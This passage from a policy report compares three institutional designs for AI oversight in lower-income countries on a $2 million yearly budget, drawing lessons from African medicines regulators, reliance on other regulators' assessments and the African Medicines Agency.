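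Six years is much less than the 17 that the fastest country needed to reach a basic threshold on the rule of law, so one agency can improve far faster than the state around it. Fees probably helped, since a company cannot legally sell a medicine without approval and pays to apply for it. The government supplies only about 12% of the budget of Tanzania's regulator and 22% of Ghana's and Nigeria's, and Zimbabwe's regulator is funded entirely by fees. An AI institute has no such income, because in most countries a company needs no permission to offer a chatbot. Outside money mattered too, and *Strengthening National Regulatory Authorities in Africa* credits a mix of government spending, donors, WHO and Gavi, the vaccine alliance.

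WHO's levels are harder to fake than a readiness index because outsiders inspect the work and can return. SAHPRA's *South Africa Maintains WHO Maturity Level 3 (ML3) for Vaccine Regulation* (2026) reports that they confirmed the country's rating again in August 2026, four years after it was first awarded. Inspections matter because an office can exist without doing much. Vandy and colleagues cite a 2020 World Bank study which found that Angola had not yet registered a single medicine and that Lesotho had no law setting out its regulator's powers. But a level describes the regulator, not the medicines on sale. Their review infers that level 3 countries face a moderate risk from bad medicines, but gives no before-and-after measure of how many are on sale. A similar rating of AI institutes would be worth having, but a donor should pair it with a count of faults that companies fixed.

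### Using another regulator's assessment

Small regulators cannot review every product from scratch. Many use reliance, which means using another regulator's assessment instead of repeating it. Suppose Tanzania has approved a malaria drug and a company wants to sell it in Malawi. The company sends Malawi's officials the Tanzanian assessment and evidence that it will supply the same product. The officials check that the two products match, then look at what differs in Malawi, such as storage in hot clinics or the language on the label. They make their own decision under Malawian law and afterwards watch for side effects.

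Reliance could shorten patients' wait for new drugs. Maluleke and colleagues cite an average of four to seven years between a new drug's approval in a rich market such as the United States and its approval in sub-Saharan Africa. One cause is that each country reviewed the drug separately and set its own requirements.

Critics worry that a regulator that only accepts others' assessments inherits their mistakes and may never learn to make its own. Even the stronger African regulators generally want proof that another country has approved a medicine, and they are short of specialists such as toxicologists. Relying on foreign assessments also takes skill, because someone has to notice when one does not fit local patients. Regulators can't easily rely on their neighbours either, because so few African agencies publish their assessments. Maluleke and colleagues name Tanzania as the exception.

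Relying on another country's assessment, as in the Malawian example, is much harder with AI. A pill approved in 2024 should be the same pill in 2026, but a developer can update a model without changing its name, and a hospital can change how a chatbot behaves by adding its own instructions and documents. A ministry that relied on a British or Singaporean test would have to record the exact version tested and let the result expire after perhaps six months or at the next update. It should also test whatever differs locally, especially the model's safeguards in local languages.

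### The African Medicines Agency

The African Medicines Agency is an African Union body, based in Kigali, that coordinates national regulators. The Union adopted the agency's treaty in February 2019, and the treaty took effect in November 2021 after the fifteenth country ratified it. The agency began work in October 2025, when its first director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, took office. It set up its technical committees only on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026).

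Darko told Adepoju (2026), in *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*, that the AMA will assess vaccines, complex products and medicines of particular public importance, such as those for malaria. It will leave paracetamol and ordinary antibiotics to national regulators, which can already handle them. Staff from the national regulators also make up the AMA's committees and so do much of its work, and the regulators remain responsible for checking what reaches local pharmacies. Darko wants the AMA to differ from pathways in which African countries rely on a decision made elsewhere. She thinks Africa has the experts, including many who assess medicines for WHO, but coordinates them badly.

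Ratification of the African Medicines Agency treaty has been slow. Rwanda ratified in 2019, and Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, became the 34th of the African Union's 55 members to do so in October 2026 (Obinna, 2026, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*). WHO's head and several ministers urged the rest to follow, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). The count was 31 in February, according to Health Policy Watch's *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty ‘Without Delay’*. At three countries every eight months, the remaining 21 would take until the middle of 2031, but the agency hopes to have all members by 2030.

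The gaps matter because only countries that have ratified can benefit directly from a continental approval. South Africa, which has one of the strongest regulators, had not ratified when Darko spoke in July. She blames long parliamentary procedures but accepts that some national regulators also feared losing authority. The agency responded by writing its five-year strategy with the heads of those regulators.

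The agency's funding is also in doubt. Each member state owes a starting contribution of $100,000, so 34 members would bring in $3.4 million if all paid. Seychelles promised double its share. The agency aims to support itself by 2030, but by July it had not published a detailed budget or staffing plan. The Pharma Letter's *Africa's drug regulator* (2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency provided funding and technical guidance, and that WHO supported the design of the agency's pilot procedures.

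Still, the AMA took over from a programme that had been aligning medicines rules across African regions since 2009, according to EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*. Darko calls the national regulators at level 3 the agency's initial backbone. A shared AI body in Africa would have neither an existing programme to take over nor comparable national regulators to rely on.

### What AI bodies already share

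Members of the measurement network already divide up testing. A small institute can contribute five people to judge answers in Kiswahili and leave Singapore to run the models, as in the ten-language exercise. But this is not reliance, because no member has to act on the results or accept another's findings in place of its own.

The Global South network will build its multilingual benchmarks with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group. Digital Watch reports that AI companies committed at the New Delhi summit to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual benchmarks, which would help if the companies follow through. Much work remains, as Masakhane, the African language network, covers only about 50 of the continent's more than 2,000 documented languages. A benchmark in Hausa would serve both Nigeria and Niger, and one in Swahili would serve much of East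 Africa, so grouping countries by language may make more sense than grouping them by region.

*South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) proposes pooling computing power regionally. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing already serves researchers across southern Africa, and a regional testing hub could work similarly. The paper also describes LatAm-GPT, a language model that Chile's national AI centre coordinates. More than 30 institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean have contributed over eight terabytes of data under licences that set out how others may use it. The contributors generally keep ownership. Testers could use similar licences to share patient questions or court files without giving up ownership.

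Past cooperation between poorer countries gives some reasons for caution. India's Pan-African e-Network, which linked African hospitals and universities with Indian ones, suffered delays and confusion over responsibilities. Brazilian farming methods damaged soils and strained water supplies in some places until farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia adapted them. Sharma and Munga leave open whether AI needs new shared institutions or could use existing ones.

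*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, compares the structure, aims and functions of existing and planned AI safety institutes in eleven places, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Britain, the United States and the EU. It concludes that poorer countries may not be able to reproduce the experience of the first institutes, because they have less money and face different risks, such as bias and low digital literacy. It also warns that the shift in some richer countries from safety towards innovation could spread. It advises giving many kinds of groups a say in running an institute, seeking a larger role in international work, and spending scarce resources strategically. This advice is sensible, but it would improve any of the three designs, so it does not help much in choosing between them.

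### Three designs on $2 million a year

A lower-middle-income country with $2 million a year for five years would have over four times what India set aside for AI safety. In 2024 Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, roughly US$7 million a year. Britain's institute had about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. South Korea's opened with a plan for about 30 people.

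The costs below are assumptions. A tester costs $50,000 a year, including taxes, equipment and travel. That is less than 60% of the lowest research salary Britain's institute advertised in 2025. In the shared design, five countries each pay in $1.5 million and keep $500,000 for officials at home. Regional testers cost $75,000 each because international bodies tend to pay more.

| Yearly spending per country | Stand-alone institute | Unit in a working regulator | Body shared by five countries |
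|---|---|---|---|
| Management, office, audits | $700,000 | $200,000 paid to the host | $300,000 |
| Computing and model access | $300,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Testers | $1,000,000 (20 people) | $1,100,000 (22 people) | $1,050,000 (14 people, of 70 in all) |
| Officials who act on results | None | $400,000 (8 people) | $500,000 (10 people, at home) |

The stand-alone institute and the unit inside an existing regulator have almost the same number of testers. The main difference is that the unit can also pay eight people to follow up, for example by visiting a lender whose system failed a test. The shared body gives each country fewer testers, but its team of 70 can include specialists in biology or cyberattacks whom one small country could not keep busy.

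Sharing an office makes more difference when the budget is small. At $1 million a year, the stand-alone institute would spend everything on its office and computers, while the unit could still employ ten people. At Canada's $7 million, if the fixed costs stayed the same, the institute could employ 120 people and the unit 130.

By the sixth year, the donor's money has run out. The stand-alone institute then needs a new $2 million line in the national budget. A regulator with $20 million a year from licence fees could fund half the unit with 5% of its income. The shared body would lose 40% of its money if two of its five members stopped paying.

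### Which regulator could host a unit

No existing regulator covers every use of AI. A central bank can take away a bank's licence, so banks listen to it, but it has little say over a hospital's chatbot. A telecoms regulator often has engineers and a steady income from licence fees, yet most AI companies do not need its licence. Giving it powers to block content would also be more dangerous than giving them to another regulator, because it has control over networks.

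A data protection authority can oversee lenders, employers, clinics and ministries, because they all handle personal data. Kenya's identity card case shows that citizens can use a data protection law against their own government. But the authority may lack money, and its powers may not cover a model that gives dangerous medical advice without using anyone's personal data. It may also be overloaded already, and adding AI to its duties could be another case of premature load bearing.

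A country could choose which institution will oversee AI based on the harm it most urgently needs to address. If it is worried about unfair lending, it could start with the central bank, and if it is worried about welfare systems, with the data protection authority. Either one should have the power to investigate without approval from the ministry that promotes AI. Nigeria's technology agency, which both promotes AI and approves government purchases of it, would be a poor model.

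### Rating the three designs

The scores in the next table are judgements, from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong), for a country with $2 million a year and one regulator that works reasonably well. A high score on capture or empty form means the design resists that problem. The totals give every row equal weight.

| Test | Stand-alone institute | Unit in a working regulator | Shared body |
|---|---|---|---|
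| Staffing | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Legal power | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to capture | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Resistance to empty form | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Survival after the donor leaves | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 18 | 12 |

The scores for legal power reflect Schwab and colleagues' finding that older bodies are far more likely than new AI bodies to have enforcement powers. A new institute usually needs a new law before anyone has to act on its findings. A shared body needs such a law in each member country, and governments that worry about sovereignty may refuse to pass it.

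A small new institute has the least protection against capture by ministers or AI companies. An established regulator usually has rules on appointments and appeals, though banks or telecoms companies may already have influence there. A shared body is harder for one minister to control, but member governments may divide its posts among their friends.

A stand-alone body can most easily become an institute in name only, because a minister can announce its opening as an achievement. A regulator can also take on AI work in name only, by giving one official a new title, but its inspectors at least have cases in which a test result would be useful. The AMA, a shared body, took more than six years to go from a treaty to a working office.

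The ranking depends most on the assumption that the host regulator works. If it is weak or corrupt, each of the unit's scores except staffing should drop by two points. That brings its total to 10, behind the shared body's 12, and a government with such a regulator might do better to rely on neighbours while it repairs its own agencies. Lesotho's medicines authority, for example, had no legal powers and would have been a poor host.

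These scores are for a country that mostly wants to oversee how local businesses and ministries use AI. If the country instead wants to test whether new American and Chinese models could help people make biological weapons, the unit lacks the right specialists and has little power over the developers. Cutting its scores for staffing and legal power to 1 each lowers its total to 13, close enough to the shared body's total that a small change in any other score could reverse their order.

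A stand-alone institute would do better if parliament gave it legal powers and a permanent budget before it opened. Its scores for legal power and survival would rise to 4 and its score for resistance to empty form to 3. Its total would then be 15, still behind the unit in a good regulator but ahead of the shared body. A much larger budget would narrow the gap further. A new body can succeed: Rwanda's medicines agency was new in 2018 and had reached WHO maturity level 3 by 2024, though companies needed its approval.

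Where a decent regulator exists, it makes sense to start the unit there and build the shared body later. Darko says that the AMA "is only as strong as its agencies", and a regional AI body would also need competent people in each member country to use its results. The unit could share work in its first year without waiting for a treaty, for example by writing Swahili test questions with neighbouring countries and running them on one country's computers.
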